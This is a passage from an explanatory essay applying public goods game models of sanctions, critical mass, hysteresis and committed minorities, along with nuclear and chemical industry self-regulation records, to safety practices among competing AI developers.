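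The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that members would have had 4.3 such accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, and had 1.3 with it. This estimate is fragile, because it is significant only at the 10% level and depends entirely on a statistical correction for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants before that correction. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

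If the reduction is real, a plausible reason is that preventing accidents paid for itself. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that safer plants save on liability and insurance, and that much of the improvement can come from closer attention by managers. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and companies could often release the chemicals legally. In terms of the public goods game, companies got back much of what they spent on preventing accidents, whereas cutting pollution mostly benefited others.

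### Why the outcomes differed

Executives in both industries pressured their less careful peers at meetings, so peer pressure alone cannot explain the difference. The two programmes differed in several other ways.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Inspectors, many from other utilities | Each company checked itself |
| Who learned of a poor result | All the chief executives, the insurer and, in serious cases, the regulator | The association, if the company reported it |
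| Cost of defecting | Higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Expulsion, never used |
| Regulator's role | Could close the plant | Left many of the reported chemicals unregulated |

The two industries also differed in shared liability. A nuclear utility could expect another utility's accident to raise its insurance costs and harm its reputation. Chemical companies shared a reputation, but King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing how the public sees pollution, without reducing pollution.

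King and Lenox therefore suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders, such as a regulator or an independent auditor. Responsible Care moved in that direction in 2005, when it began requiring third-party certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

There are good reasons to distrust the comparison. In the 1980s, most American households could buy electricity from only one utility, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a less careful one. Utilities could also share what they learned more freely than companies with trade secrets, and there were only a few dozen utilities, compared with about 1,500 chemical firms. Three Mile Island also frightened every utility at once, so INPO may have succeeded mainly because the utilities already wanted it to. AI developers are few, like the utilities, but they compete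 at least as hard as chemical companies, and they adopted their first safety frameworks without sanctions.

These objections make it impossible to say how much of INPO's success came from its sanctions. But weak competition and a common fear were not enough at Peach Bottom, which had a local monopoly, a recent disaster in its own state and repeated warnings from its peers, and still neglected safety until the regulator closed it. The difference between accidents and pollution in the chemical industry, if it holds up, also avoids most of these objections, because it concerns the same companies in the same programme.

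Neither industry's record is evidence of what a committed minority can do. The nuclear utilities moved together, so there was no minority for the others to follow. Responsible Care began with about 9% of chemical firms and had about 11% six years later. Its members were not cutting their emissions any faster than other firms, so they set no example on pollution, and the small rise in membership is not a case of a committed minority failing to tip the rest. Lock-in is not needed to explain their record either. Cutting pollution cost money and skipping it carried no penalty, so a company would have saved money by defecting even if all the others had complied.

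## The 2012 model: sanctions, critical mass and hysteresis

Penalties can leave a company worse off for skipping a safety practice than for following it. If the companies that comply also penalise those that don't, a defector faces more penalties as compliance spreads, and past some point it does better by complying. Hintze and Adami, both at Michigan State University, calculated where that point lies in a paper released in 2012 and published in *Physical Biology* in 2015.

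The 2012 model was built to study how cooperation evolves, among bacteria for example, so its players do not reason or make agreements. Strategies that earn more leave more copies of themselves. The nearest equivalent in an industry is a company that copies its most successful rival.

### Four strategies

The game starts as an ordinary public goods game, in which a contributor gets back ξ = r/n from its own token. Any player can then fine the defectors in its group.

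In a group of five, each fine lowers the defector's payoff by β/4 and the payoff of the player who imposes it by γ/4. Hintze and Adami mostly set β to 0.8 and γ to 0.2, so the defector loses 0.2 per fine and the punishing player loses 0.05. A defector fined by all four other players loses 0.8, and a player who fines four defectors loses 0.2.

Each player chooses whether to contribute or defect and whether to fine defectors, which makes four strategies. In the table, m is the number of other players who contribute, ρ_D is the share of the others who defect, and ρ_P is the share who impose fines.

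| Strategy | Contributes | Fines defectors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain contributor | Yes | No | ξ(m + 1) − 1 |
| "Moralist" | Yes | Yes | ξ(m + 1) − 1 − γρ_D |
| Plain defector | No | No | ξm − βρ_P |
| "Immoralist" | No | Yes | ξm − βρ_P − γρ_D |

Without fines, a player in a group of five with r = 3 earns 0.4 more by defecting, however many others contribute. The next table shows the same group when every contributor fines every defector.

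| Other players who contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from defecting | Advantage of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.40 |

Defecting is still better when two of the others contribute, but contributing is better when three do. The fines have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A lone contributor now loses 0.6 instead of 0.4, because it also has to pay to fine the four defectors.

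### The critical mass

A player who switches from defecting to contributing gives up 1, gets back ξ, and no longer pays fines of βρ_P. If it imposes no fines itself, its payoff changes by

ξ − 1 + βρ_P

The number of other contributors, m, has dropped out, because contributors and defectors share equally in what the others put in.

Immoralists pay twice, once for the fines they receive and once for those they impose, and in the simulations they soon died out. Hintze and Adami therefore assume that only contributors impose fines, each with probability π. The share of players who impose them is then π(1 − ρ_D). The fines also cost each contributor γπρ_D on average, so the full advantage of contributing is

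ξ − 1 + βπ(1 − ρ_D) − γπρ_D = ξ − 1 + βπ − π(β + γ)ρ_D

With r = 3 and π = 1, this comes to 0.4 − ρ_D, which gives the last column of the table above. The advantage is zero when the share of contributors is

ρ* = (1 − ξ + γπ) / (π(β + γ))

This share is the critical mass. If more players than this contribute, contributors earn more than defectors and their share grows. If fewer do, it shrinks.

Without sanctions, π is 0 and the advantage of contributing is ξ − 1, whatever the others do. Contributors die out when ξ is below 1 and take over when it is above 1. At exactly 1, neither contributors nor defectors have an advantage, whatever the mixture. Because this is the only neutral value of ξ, a population's past doesn't affect where it ends up.

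With sanctions, a population of contributors is stable against a lone defector when ξ is above 1 − βπ, and a population of defectors is stable against a lone contributor when ξ is below 1 + γπ. Between these limits, both states are stable. With groups of five, β = 0.8, γ = 0.2 and π = 1, the limits correspond to r = 1 and r = 6.

| r | ξ | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 40% |
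| 5 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0% |

If contributors impose only half as many fines (π = 0.5), the critical mass at r = 4 rises from 40% to 60%. The range in which both states are stable also shrinks, to between r = 3 and r = 5.5. At r = 3, where 60% contributors would have been enough with full enforcement, defectors now take over even when almost everyone starts as a contributor.

Hintze and Adami's model has no players committed to complying whatever the consequences, but companies with that commitment would count towards the critical mass like other contributors. The percentages also assume a large population, and chance matters more among a handful of firms.

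### Raising and lowering r

Suppose everyone defects, π is 1, and r slowly rises from below 1. At r = 4 a group of 40% could start a change, but no such group exists, so nothing happens. At r = 5 a contributor gets back the full value of its token, but a lone contributor still loses 0.2 by fining the four defectors around it. The token returns enough to cover that loss only above r = 6. Contributors then spread from any starting number, and soon everyone contributes.

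Now r slowly falls. At r = 4 everyone still contributes, although everyone defected at the same value on the way up. At r = 3 a lone defector would save 0.4 by keeping its token but pay 0.8 in fines. Compliance collapses only when r drops below 1, and restoring it would take an r above 6. One sentence in Hintze and Adami's paper swaps the rising and falling cases, but their equations give the order described here.

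With these numbers, compliance ends at the point where it stops being worthwhile for the group. A larger fine could sustain compliance below r = 1, where everyone would be better off without the practice, so hysteresis can preserve a wasteful norm as well as a useful one.

The weakness in the upper part of the loop is that defection lasts beyond r = 5 only because contributors have to impose fines. If they could contribute without fining anybody, a lone contributor would do better than the defectors once r passed 5. Even when many players contribute, each would rather leave the fining to the others. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014), which reviews simulations of this kind, calls such players second-order free riders, because they contribute to the pot but not to its enforcement. The derivation treats π as fixed, but players who could choose π would tend to lower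 it.

### The simulations

In Hintze and Adami's simulations, the agents' tendency to impose fines could evolve. Each of 1,024 agents had one gene for its probability of contributing and another for its probability of fining defectors, and each played with four randomly chosen opponents. After every round, copies of other agents replaced 2% of the population, and agents that had earned more were more likely to be copied. When an agent was copied, each gene had a 2% chance of mutating to a random number. A run lasted 500,000 rounds, or about 10,000 generations.

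At r = 3 the agents ended up neither contributing nor fining defectors. At r = 4 they contributed about 70% of the time and fined defectors about 20% of the time. At r = 5 nearly all of them contributed, and they fined defectors about 40% of the time. The higher rate of fining comes from random drift, not stricter enforcement. When there are hardly any defectors, an agent that would fine them earns about the same as one that wouldn't, so the gene for fining drifts at random and its average approaches one half.

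Fines still made a large difference. With fines possible, contributing became common just above r = 4. When Hintze and Adami switched them off, the agents' contribution rate did not reach 50% until r was close to 5.

In another test, all the agents fined defectors at the same fixed rate, whether or not they contributed themselves. As that rate rose, the value of r at which the agents contributed half the time fell in a straight line, from 5 with no fines to 3 when agents fined defectors half the time and 1 when they always did. The equations predict this, because if contributors and defectors impose fines equally often, a defector's fines don't depend on how many players contribute. ρ_D then drops out of the advantage of contributing, leaving a single threshold and no critical mass. By the same reasoning, a regulator that catches a fixed share of defectors would make compliance easier to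 reach without creating a second stable state.

To look for hysteresis, Hintze and Adami slowly raised and then lowered r, averaging over 100 runs. Contributing collapsed near r = 4.15 when r was falling, but defection lasted well beyond that value when r was rising. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* shows a version of the experiment with a mutation rate of 1%, in which the population switched at about 4.7 going up and 4.2 going down.

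Both switches are far from the limits of 6 and 1 that the equations give for π = 1. On the way down, this is probably mainly because the agents imposed few fines. In the equations, the collapse comes at r = 4.2 if π is 0.2, which is about the rate that Hintze and Adami observed at r = 4. On the way up, mutation kept producing new contributors, so a large enough group could appear by chance. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (2010), a forerunner of the model, suggested that defection might last until chance supplied a "seed" of contributors, and found that the change was more gradual when mutation was more frequent. In an industry, the equivalent of a mutation might be a company trying a safety practice for reasons unrelated to profit.

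Hintze and Adami also found weak hysteresis when fines were impossible, although *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* describes it as essentially absent. The equations predict none. A plausible explanation is that contributors and defectors earn nearly the same when ξ is close to 1, so the population changes too slowly to keep up with r. Such a lag would disappear if r changed slowly enough. Similarly, a real company that takes two years to change its policies may look locked into the old ones during that time.

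The drifting gene for fines also makes compliance less secure. If agents that would fine defectors become rare by chance, defecting becomes profitable again and defectors return. Fining them then becomes advantageous, so moralists spread and drive them out. Hintze and Adami therefore expect periods of compliance and defection to alternate near the critical value of r. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) finds cycles in a different model, where the strength of punishment responds directly to the level of cooperation. With other settings, that model has either two stable states or a steady level of cooperation.

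### The meaning of "supercritical"

Defection that survives above the critical value of r resembles supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point. One could call it supercritical by analogy, but that word has nearly the opposite meaning in bifurcation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how stable states appear and disappear as conditions change.

Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Early warning of critical transitions* that in a supercritical transition the new state grows smoothly out of the old one. In a subcritical transition the system can jump to a distant state, and a large enough disturbance can trigger the jump before conditions reach the threshold. Hysteresis is a feature of subcritical transitions. Diagrams in *Supercriticality to subcriticality in dynamo transitions* (2012), a study of how moving fluids generate magnetic fields, illustrate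 this.

A short calculation shows which kind Hintze and Adami's model has. Kuehn and Bick (2020), in *A Universal Route to Explosive Phenomena*, describe the growth of something rare, such as contributors among defectors, by the equation

dx/dt = px + ax²

Here x is the contributors' share of the population and p is their growth rate when they are very rare. The transition is supercritical if a is negative, which means growth slows as x increases, and subcritical if a is positive, which means growth speeds up. In the model with sanctions, p is ξ − 1 − γπ. At the threshold a is π(β + γ), which is positive because each new contributor adds to the fines on defectors, so the transition is subcritical. Without sanctions, a is zero at the threshold, and the population switches abruptly but has no hysteresis.

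Kuehn and Bick also prove that adding almost any extra effect to a model with a smooth transition can make the transition abrupt, if the effect is strong enough. Abrupt change is therefore common in models, and finding it in another model is weak evidence that an industry will change abruptly. Sanders and colleagues tried to tell smooth and abrupt transitions apart in advance from a system's small fluctuations. Their method worked better with longer records and closer to the transition, where the system was also more likely to jump by accident. AI developers have published only a handful of safety policies, which is far too short a record for this method.

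### Benefits that appear only above a threshold

An industry can also have a critical mass without sanctions, if a safety practice is a threshold good, useful only once enough companies follow it. Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc studied this case in *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*. They placed between 10,000 and a million simulated players on a grid. Each player played in several overlapping groups with its neighbours and tended to copy neighbours who earned more. Half the players contributed at the start.

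The results depended on how many contributors a group needed. In groups of 25 with ξ = 0.6 and a threshold of two, a modest number of contributors survived alongside defectors, because extra contributors added no benefit once a group had two. With a threshold of 22, contributors almost never reached it and soon died out. With a threshold of 17, contributing became widespread, because some clusters of contributors happened to reach 17 at the start, earned much more than the defectors around them, and spread as their neighbours copied them. In groups of five with ordinary additive benefits, contributors always died out when ξ was below 0.7.

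This mechanism requires that players interact mostly with their neighbours, so that contributors can cluster. Szolnoki and Perc note that in populations where anyone can meet anyone, earlier work found that thresholds lead to a lasting mixture of contributors and defectors, with more contributors at higher thresholds. A few AI developers that all compete with one another are probably closer to this second case.

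*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the grid and adds a risk of disaster. In the main example, groups of five play a public goods game with r = 2.3, and a disaster lowers each member's payoff by 4. The chance of disaster rises from 0 with no defectors to 75% with one and 99.6% with four, so a fifth hardly changes it.

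A player whose four partners all contribute would save 0.54 by defecting, but its expected loss from disaster would rise by about 3. If the four partners all defect, a player that contributes gives up the same 0.54 and reduces its expected loss by only about 0.01. General compliance and general defection are therefore both stable without fines. In Li and colleagues' equations, the critical mass is about 54%.

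In an extended version of the model, players can pay an extra 0.4 for a protective measure that lowers the risk for the whole group, defectors included, once at least two members pay for it. A lone adopter gets no benefit, so the measure cannot spread from a few adopters when nearly everyone defects, even if it would remove all the risk. However, if it removes more than about 53% of the risk, a third stable state appears in which some players pay for protection and the rest defect. At 90%, the two groups are about equal in size. Requiring three or four adopters instead of two raises the 53% threshold to 66% or 83%, respectively.

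A half-compliant industry may therefore be stable rather than moving towards full compliance or back to defection. In Li and colleagues' model, universal protection never lasts, because once there are no defectors, a player can drop the measure and save 0.4 without facing greater risk. Hintze and Adami's model has no such stable mixture, since any share of contributors other than ρ* either grows or shrinks.

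### The four quantities among AI developers

For AI developers, r is the total benefit they receive from each dollar one of them spends on a safety practice. The spending is becoming easier to see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's estimate for one week in 2026. But the 6% leaves out the cost of delayed releases and does not measure the benefit to developers.

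Estimates of the return still come from models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on would cut the probability of a catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. Calculating r from such figures would also require knowing how much of a catastrophe's cost would fall on the developers.

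β is the full penalty for defecting, as a fraction of what compliance would have cost. Legal fines are the easiest part to measure. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), New York's law on advanced AI allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation and $3 million for later ones. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than $4 million an hour. If delaying a model for safety tests cost its developer $100 million, the largest fine would amount to a β of 0.03.

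Damage to a developer's reputation could matter more. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI a failing grade in its safety index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Nobody has measured how many customers or employees a developer loses because of a failing grade.

γ is what it costs a complying developer to penalise a defector. When xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it had not disclosed any safety testing, as Fortune (2025) reported. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. One of them, Boaz Barak of OpenAI, wrote of being reluctant to post about a competitor, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Public criticism of a rival can look self-serving, and the rival may answer in kind. These costs are probably small next to the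 cost of delaying a model, but there is no estimate of them.

π is the probability that a complying developer imposes a penalty at all, and it may be very low. In September 2026 an accusation that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law came from the Midas Project, an outside watchdog, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported. The chance that outsiders notice a violation is also unknown. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that the Californian law trusts companies to disclose evidence about their own practices and gives government bodies the power to check it. They write that the state still has to strengthen its capacity for independent evaluation.

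If watchdogs and governments impose most of the penalties, two stable states can exist only when those penalties become more frequent or more severe as more developers comply. That could happen, because a missing test report probably looks worse when every rival has published one.

### What the model predicts for an industry

If sanctions of this kind govern a safety norm, an industry should show five patterns:

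1. **Two states under like conditions.** The same costs, benefits and penalties can go with general compliance at one time and general defection at another. A fall in compliance after the practice became more expensive would not count as evidence, because companies without any critical mass would respond in the same way.
2. **Small groups of adopters fade and large ones spread.** With r = 4 and full enforcement, a group of 30% would shrink and a group of 50% would grow. A small group that keeps complying for years without attracting others fits neither outcome, unless its members are committed or gain from the practice themselves.
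3. **Recovery needs better conditions than those at which compliance collapsed.** An industry that stopped testing when customers lost interest would not resume just because their interest returned to its earlier level. This is the hardest pattern to explain by current costs and benefits alone, although slow decisions could imitate it for a while.
4. **Change is abrupt.** Most companies should switch within a short time, after a long period in which incentives shifted and behaviour did not. A law that took effect on a single day, or an accident that frightened every company at once, could produce the same pattern without a critical mass.
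5. **Enforcement decays after success.** Once nearly everyone complies, companies have few defectors to penalise and little reason to stay ready to do so. The next company to defect may then go unpunished, and others may follow it.

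## When committed contributors fail to move the rest, 2019 to 2024

The volunteers who chose names for faces benefited from following a large enough minority, but a company that follows a rival in running costly safety tests may not. Since 2019, researchers have put players who always contribute into games where following others is rewarded and games where it isn't, and the results have been very different.

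### Committed players in two games

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated populations of 10,000 in which some members always contributed, and measured how many of the others came to do the same. The players met in pairs, with payoffs such as these:

| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 1 | 1 |
| I contribute, the other defects | −0.5 | −0.5 |
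| I defect, the other contributes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a defector always earns 0.5 more than a contributor. In the stag hunt, a player earns 0.5 more by doing the same as the other player, so contributing earns more than defecting once more than half the population contributes. After each round, a player could copy another player picked at random, and was more likely to do so if that player had earned more.

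In the stag hunt, hardly any ordinary players contributed when the committed share was below about 15%, and all of them did when it was higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a large committed minority made almost no difference.

### How closely players follow payoffs

The threshold in the stag hunt varies. When Cardillo and Masuda analysed an infinitely large population, they got thresholds of about 0.4 and 0.08 committed players per ordinary player. These equal about 29% and 7% of all players, compared with 15% in the simulation.

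Most of the remaining variation comes from how closely players follow payoffs. A few committed players among many defectors earn about 0.5 less than the defectors. Copying them is a mistake, at least in the short run, and the minority needs enough players to make that mistake for contributors to reach the number at which contributing earns more than defecting. The table shows how often players make this mistake under the copying rule that Cardillo and Masuda used.

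| How closely players follow payoffs | Chance of copying someone who earned 0.5 less | Committed share needed in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Loosely | 38% | 7% |
| Closely | 0.7% | 29% |
| Very closely | Practically zero | No tipping point found |

In the last row, the committed players get no help from mistakes, so with these payoffs they would have to make up about half the population themselves.

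The simulation used the middle setting, but the switch came at 15% rather than 29%. Luck may explain part of the gap. Each player had only about ten games per round, so some contributors happened to meet several other contributors and earned more than the defectors who then copied them.

People seem to follow payoffs fairly loosely. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (Masuda, 2012) cites an experiment in which volunteers playing a prisoner's dilemma failed to copy the most successful player about 30% of the time. Companies with shareholders and finance departments probably make fewer such mistakes, so a minority would find them harder to move.

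In the prisoner's dilemma, loose imitation produces some contributors but no tipping point. With one committed player for every four ordinary ones, about 39% of the ordinary players contribute at any time if they follow payoffs loosely, and less than 0.2% if they follow payoffs closely, according to Cardillo and Masuda's formula. These shares rise smoothly as the committed group grows. If the committed players left, contributing would die out, whereas in the stag hunt it would continue.

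Committed players can even reduce the number of other contributors. Cardillo and Masuda found this in the hawk-dove game, where a player does best by doing the opposite of the other player. With their payoffs, half the population contributes when nobody is committed. If players follow payoffs very closely, half the population still contributes when 20% are committed, so the share of ordinary players who contribute falls from half to 37.5%. In the earlier threshold example, once three of the five suppliers were committed to testing, the other two could react the same way.

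### Two exceptions

The prisoner's dilemma did have a threshold under another copying rule, replicator dynamics, in which a player copies someone drawn from the whole population and high earners are more likely to be drawn. But Cardillo and Masuda had to add a constant to every payoff to keep it positive, which makes the differences between players' payoffs matter less. Even at the strictest setting they tried, players were about half as likely to copy a lone contributor among defectors as one of the defectors.

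The size of this threshold is unclear. Cardillo and Masuda's main text gives 0.3 committed players per ordinary player for every game, or 23% of everyone. A table in their appendix gives 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma (33% of everyone) and 0.06 for the stag hunt (6%). Whatever the threshold, defecting still earns 0.5 more than cooperating after the whole population has switched, so general compliance lasts only as long as the committed players stay.

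The other exception involves networks in which a few members have many more connections than the rest. In networks of 1,000 players with an average of six neighbours each, contributing in the prisoner's dilemma rose markedly once more than 25% of the players were committed. The effect was clear only when a player's payoff was the sum of its earnings from games with all its neighbours. A contributor with a hundred neighbours could then earn more than a defector with three, and its neighbours copied it. When Cardillo and Masuda divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, the shape of the network mattered much less. Like clustering on a grid, this mechanism probably matters little among a few AI developers that all compete with one another.

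### Agents that always contribute and agents that copy

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) returns to the public goods game, this time without fines, and replaces some players with programmed agents. Hintze and Adami wanted to know what rules a government should set for AI systems that deal with people, but the agents can equally stand for companies with a fixed policy. The 1,024 players evolved over 10,000 generations and played in groups of five.

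When the agents always contributed, the ordinary players began to contribute at about r = 5, whether the agents made up none of their partners or most of them. Total contributions rose only by what the agents themselves put in. "Being a good citizen is more costly than being a leech," Adami said in a Michigan State University news item, and adding more good citizens does not change that.

Hintze and Adami then let each player decide how often the agents around it would contribute. The players evolved to make the agents contribute, but below r = 5 they still defected themselves. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who could program other people's self-driving cars to let him or her merge, so that the other cars wait and the driver loses nothing.

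Only agents that copied the player made a difference. Suppose one of a player's four partners is a copier and r is 3, so each token in the pot returns 0.6 to every member of the group. A player who contributes one token then adds two to the pot, its own and the copier's, and gets back 1.2. Without the copier, it would get back only 0.6.

In general, if each player has k partners and a share ρ_A of them are copiers, contributing pays when

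r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρ_A k + 1)

With four partners and no copiers, r must be at least 5. With 25% copiers it must be at least 2.5, and with 50% about 1.7. If all the partners are copiers, contributing benefits the individual as soon as it benefits the group, at r = 1. The simulations matched the formula.

This formula does not include the number of other contributors. With one copier and r = 3, a player gains 0.2 by contributing even if everyone else defects. A population with enough copiers has no critical mass and no hysteresis, because even the first contributor gains by contributing.

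Real companies could not copy in this way. The agents make the same choice as the player at the same moment and without error, which Hintze and Adami acknowledge is an idealisation. Each game also counts only one player's score, so an agent never has to copy two players who make different choices, as a developer with five rivals often would. The developer would also have to find out what a rival had done before matching it, so a rival that started testing would pay for the tests first and might wait months for the benefit. The rival might also claim to have run tests that it had skipped.

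Copying with a delay can still work when players meet repeatedly. In *Impact of Committed Minorities*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) put committed players into a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found tipping points both with and without a network. Minorities that always contributed could convert everyone when players followed payoffs loosely. When players followed payoffs closely, the minorities that succeeded contributed conditionally, often by playing tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. The second result is more relevant to companies if they follow profits closely.

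In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) derived a formula for the minimum share of a network that agents must make up before ordinary players contribute over half the time in the long run. If everyone has four neighbours and contributing costs 40% of the benefit it gives a neighbour, agents that reward contributors but not defectors must make up more than 20% of the network. Neutral agents, which treat contributors and defectors alike, would have to exceed 50%. Too many agents of either kind reduced contributing again, because they kept contributors apart, which stopped the behaviour from spreading. The formula applies only when payoffs have a slight influence on whom people copy.

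### A committed bloc in the 2012 model

A minority can also make compliance earn more than defection by fining defectors. The figures below show how large a committed bloc would have to be. They are calculated from the payoffs in Hintze and Adami's 2012 model, which has a critical mass of contributors, and are not results from their simulations. The calculations assume a large population in which everyone outside the bloc starts as a defector and switches to whatever earns more.

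Let z be the bloc's share of the population. If a player switches from defecting to contributing and fines nobody, its payoff changes by ξ − 1 + βρ_P, where ρ_P is the share of other players who impose fines.

If the bloc contributes but never fines anyone, ρ_P is 0 and the change is ξ − 1. At r = 4 in groups of five, ξ is 0.8. A newcomer then loses 0.2 whatever the bloc's size, so no bloc smaller than the whole population is enough.

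If every member of the bloc always fines defectors, ρ_P is z, and contributing pays when

z > (1 − ξ) / β

With r = 4 and β = 0.8, this is 25%. Centola and colleagues also found 25% for names, but the match is a coincidence, since the figure here depends on the size of the fine.

Newcomers may also have to fine defectors themselves, for example because the bloc counts anyone who fails to do so as a defector. Joining then costs them more, and the bloc has to reach the full critical mass, which is 40% at r = 4 and γ = 0.2.

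| r | Bloc only contributes | Bloc fines, newcomers need not | Bloc fines, newcomers must too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never enough | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | Never enough | 25% | 40% |
| 4.5 | Never enough | 12.5% | 30% |

Suppose r is 4 and 30% of the population belongs to a bloc that fines defectors. While the rest defect, each defector earns 0.72 but would earn 0.76 by contributing without fining anyone, so defectors have a reason to switch. A member of the bloc earns only 0.62, because fining others reduces its earnings. With a bloc of 20%, a defector earns 0.48 and would earn only 0.44 by contributing, so nobody switches. If everyone contributes, each earns 3.

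A bloc of 30% can create general compliance at r = 4, but the compliance depends on the bloc. If the newcomers never fine anyone and the bloc disbands, each of them can save 0.2 by defecting, and the norm collapses. The bloc has little reason to disband, because it loses nothing by staying ready to fine while everyone complies. A norm that sustains itself requires the larger bloc of 40%. Under that norm, newcomers also fine defectors, so compliance can survive without the bloc because a lone defector would save 0.2 but lose 0.8 in fines.

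With six developers, the same fines and the same ξ of 0.8 (so r is 4.8), a defector saves 0.2 by defecting and loses 0.16 for each rival that fines it. It therefore takes two committed developers that fine to make defection unprofitable. If newcomers must fine as well, a newcomer only breaks even with two committed developers, so three are needed.

These results depend on a large fine. If the bloc fines only half the defectors it meets, the 25% becomes 50%. The largest fine in New York's AI law, for which we calculated a β of 0.03 earlier, would not change anyone's choice at r = 4, even if every other player imposed it.

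In such a game, a minority that wants others to follow it therefore has to make a rival's payoff depend on whether the rival complies, either by penalising defectors or by complying only if its rivals do. A developer that promises to keep testing regardless of what its rivals do gives up the second option, since a rival benefits from its tests either way. Anthropic has since moved from unilateral commitments towards conditional ones. But with conditional commitments, no developer will start if each is waiting for the others.

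### Leading by example

Someone who believes in leading by example could reply that the pioneer never meant to change its rivals' incentives. A developer that tests its models and stays in business shows that testing is affordable, and rivals that had overestimated the cost may follow.

A pioneer could well show its rivals that tests cost less than they think. Suppose a developer gets back 0.8 from the tests it pays for, and its rivals think the tests cost 1. The pioneer runs them and finds that they cost 0.7. Each rival now sees that it would gain 0.1 by testing, whatever anyone else does. The rivals had misjudged the payoffs and were never in a prisoner's dilemma, so one convincing example may be enough to move them all.

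If the tests cost 0.9, the rivals learn that too and keep defecting. If the pioneer loses customers to faster competitors, its example shows the rivals that testing is more expensive than they thought. Leading by example therefore works only if safety is in fact cheap enough to pay for itself.

Rivals also learn little from a committed pioneer's decision to act. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022) analyses a leader who acts first and knows something about whether a joint effort is worthwhile. Followers can infer what the leader knows from what the leader does, because the leader would have acted differently on different information. A developer that would test at any cost reveals nothing about that cost by deciding to test. Its rivals have to wait for its results, such as how long its releases were delayed and whether its customers stayed.

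The followers may also trust their own information more than the leader's. In *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (2023), followers with precise private information sometimes fail to coordinate where less informed followers would have, even when the leader makes the efficient choice. Rival AI developers train similar models and can estimate what tests would cost them, so they probably learn more from the pioneer about how customers and regulators respond than about costs.

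An example can also change what developers expect of one another. In a stag hunt between two developers, that is enough to get the second to contribute, because a developer that knows its rival is committed does best to contribute too. It is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer does best not to contribute whatever its rival does.

Persuading people to contribute might work when setting an example doesn't. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) describes a public goods game in which players also have opinions about contributing. They are influenced by the opinions of people they listen to and dislike acting against their own opinions. Without opinions, everyone would end up defecting. In a simulation based on real contacts in a village in Malawi, the players split into clusters of contributors and defectors. When Ye and colleagues made 15 of the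 best-connected players committed supporters of contributing, everyone ended up contributing.

The committed villagers succeeded by sharing their opinions. Ye and colleagues point out that contributing silently would have had no effect, because a player's choice in their model does not depend directly on other people's actions. General compliance also requires that acting against their opinions bothers people more than contributing costs them. A company is not bothered in that way, but its employees may be. If they refuse to work on an untested model, or leave for a more careful competitor, they change the company's actual payoffs by making it more expensive to defect.

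These explanations can be told apart by what followers do when the pioneer stops. Developers that took up testing because they learned it was cheap should continue, since it is in their own interest. Those that tested because the pioneer would otherwise have penalised them or stopped its own testing should stop, unless enough other developers have begun to enforce the norm too.

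## Models and experiments with a few racing developers, 2019 to 2026

Most of the models described so far have hundreds or thousands of equal players. The AI industry has perhaps six leading developers, and they are far from equal.

### Six firms instead of thousands

Among six firms, the share of contributors can only be 0%, 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% or 100%, whereas in a large population it can take almost any value. Any critical mass from 35% to 49% therefore means three firms. If customers' growing interest in safety lowered the critical mass from 49% to 35%, two contributors would still be too few to tip the other four. A further fall to 32% would make two enough. A single firm's decision can also take the industry past the threshold.

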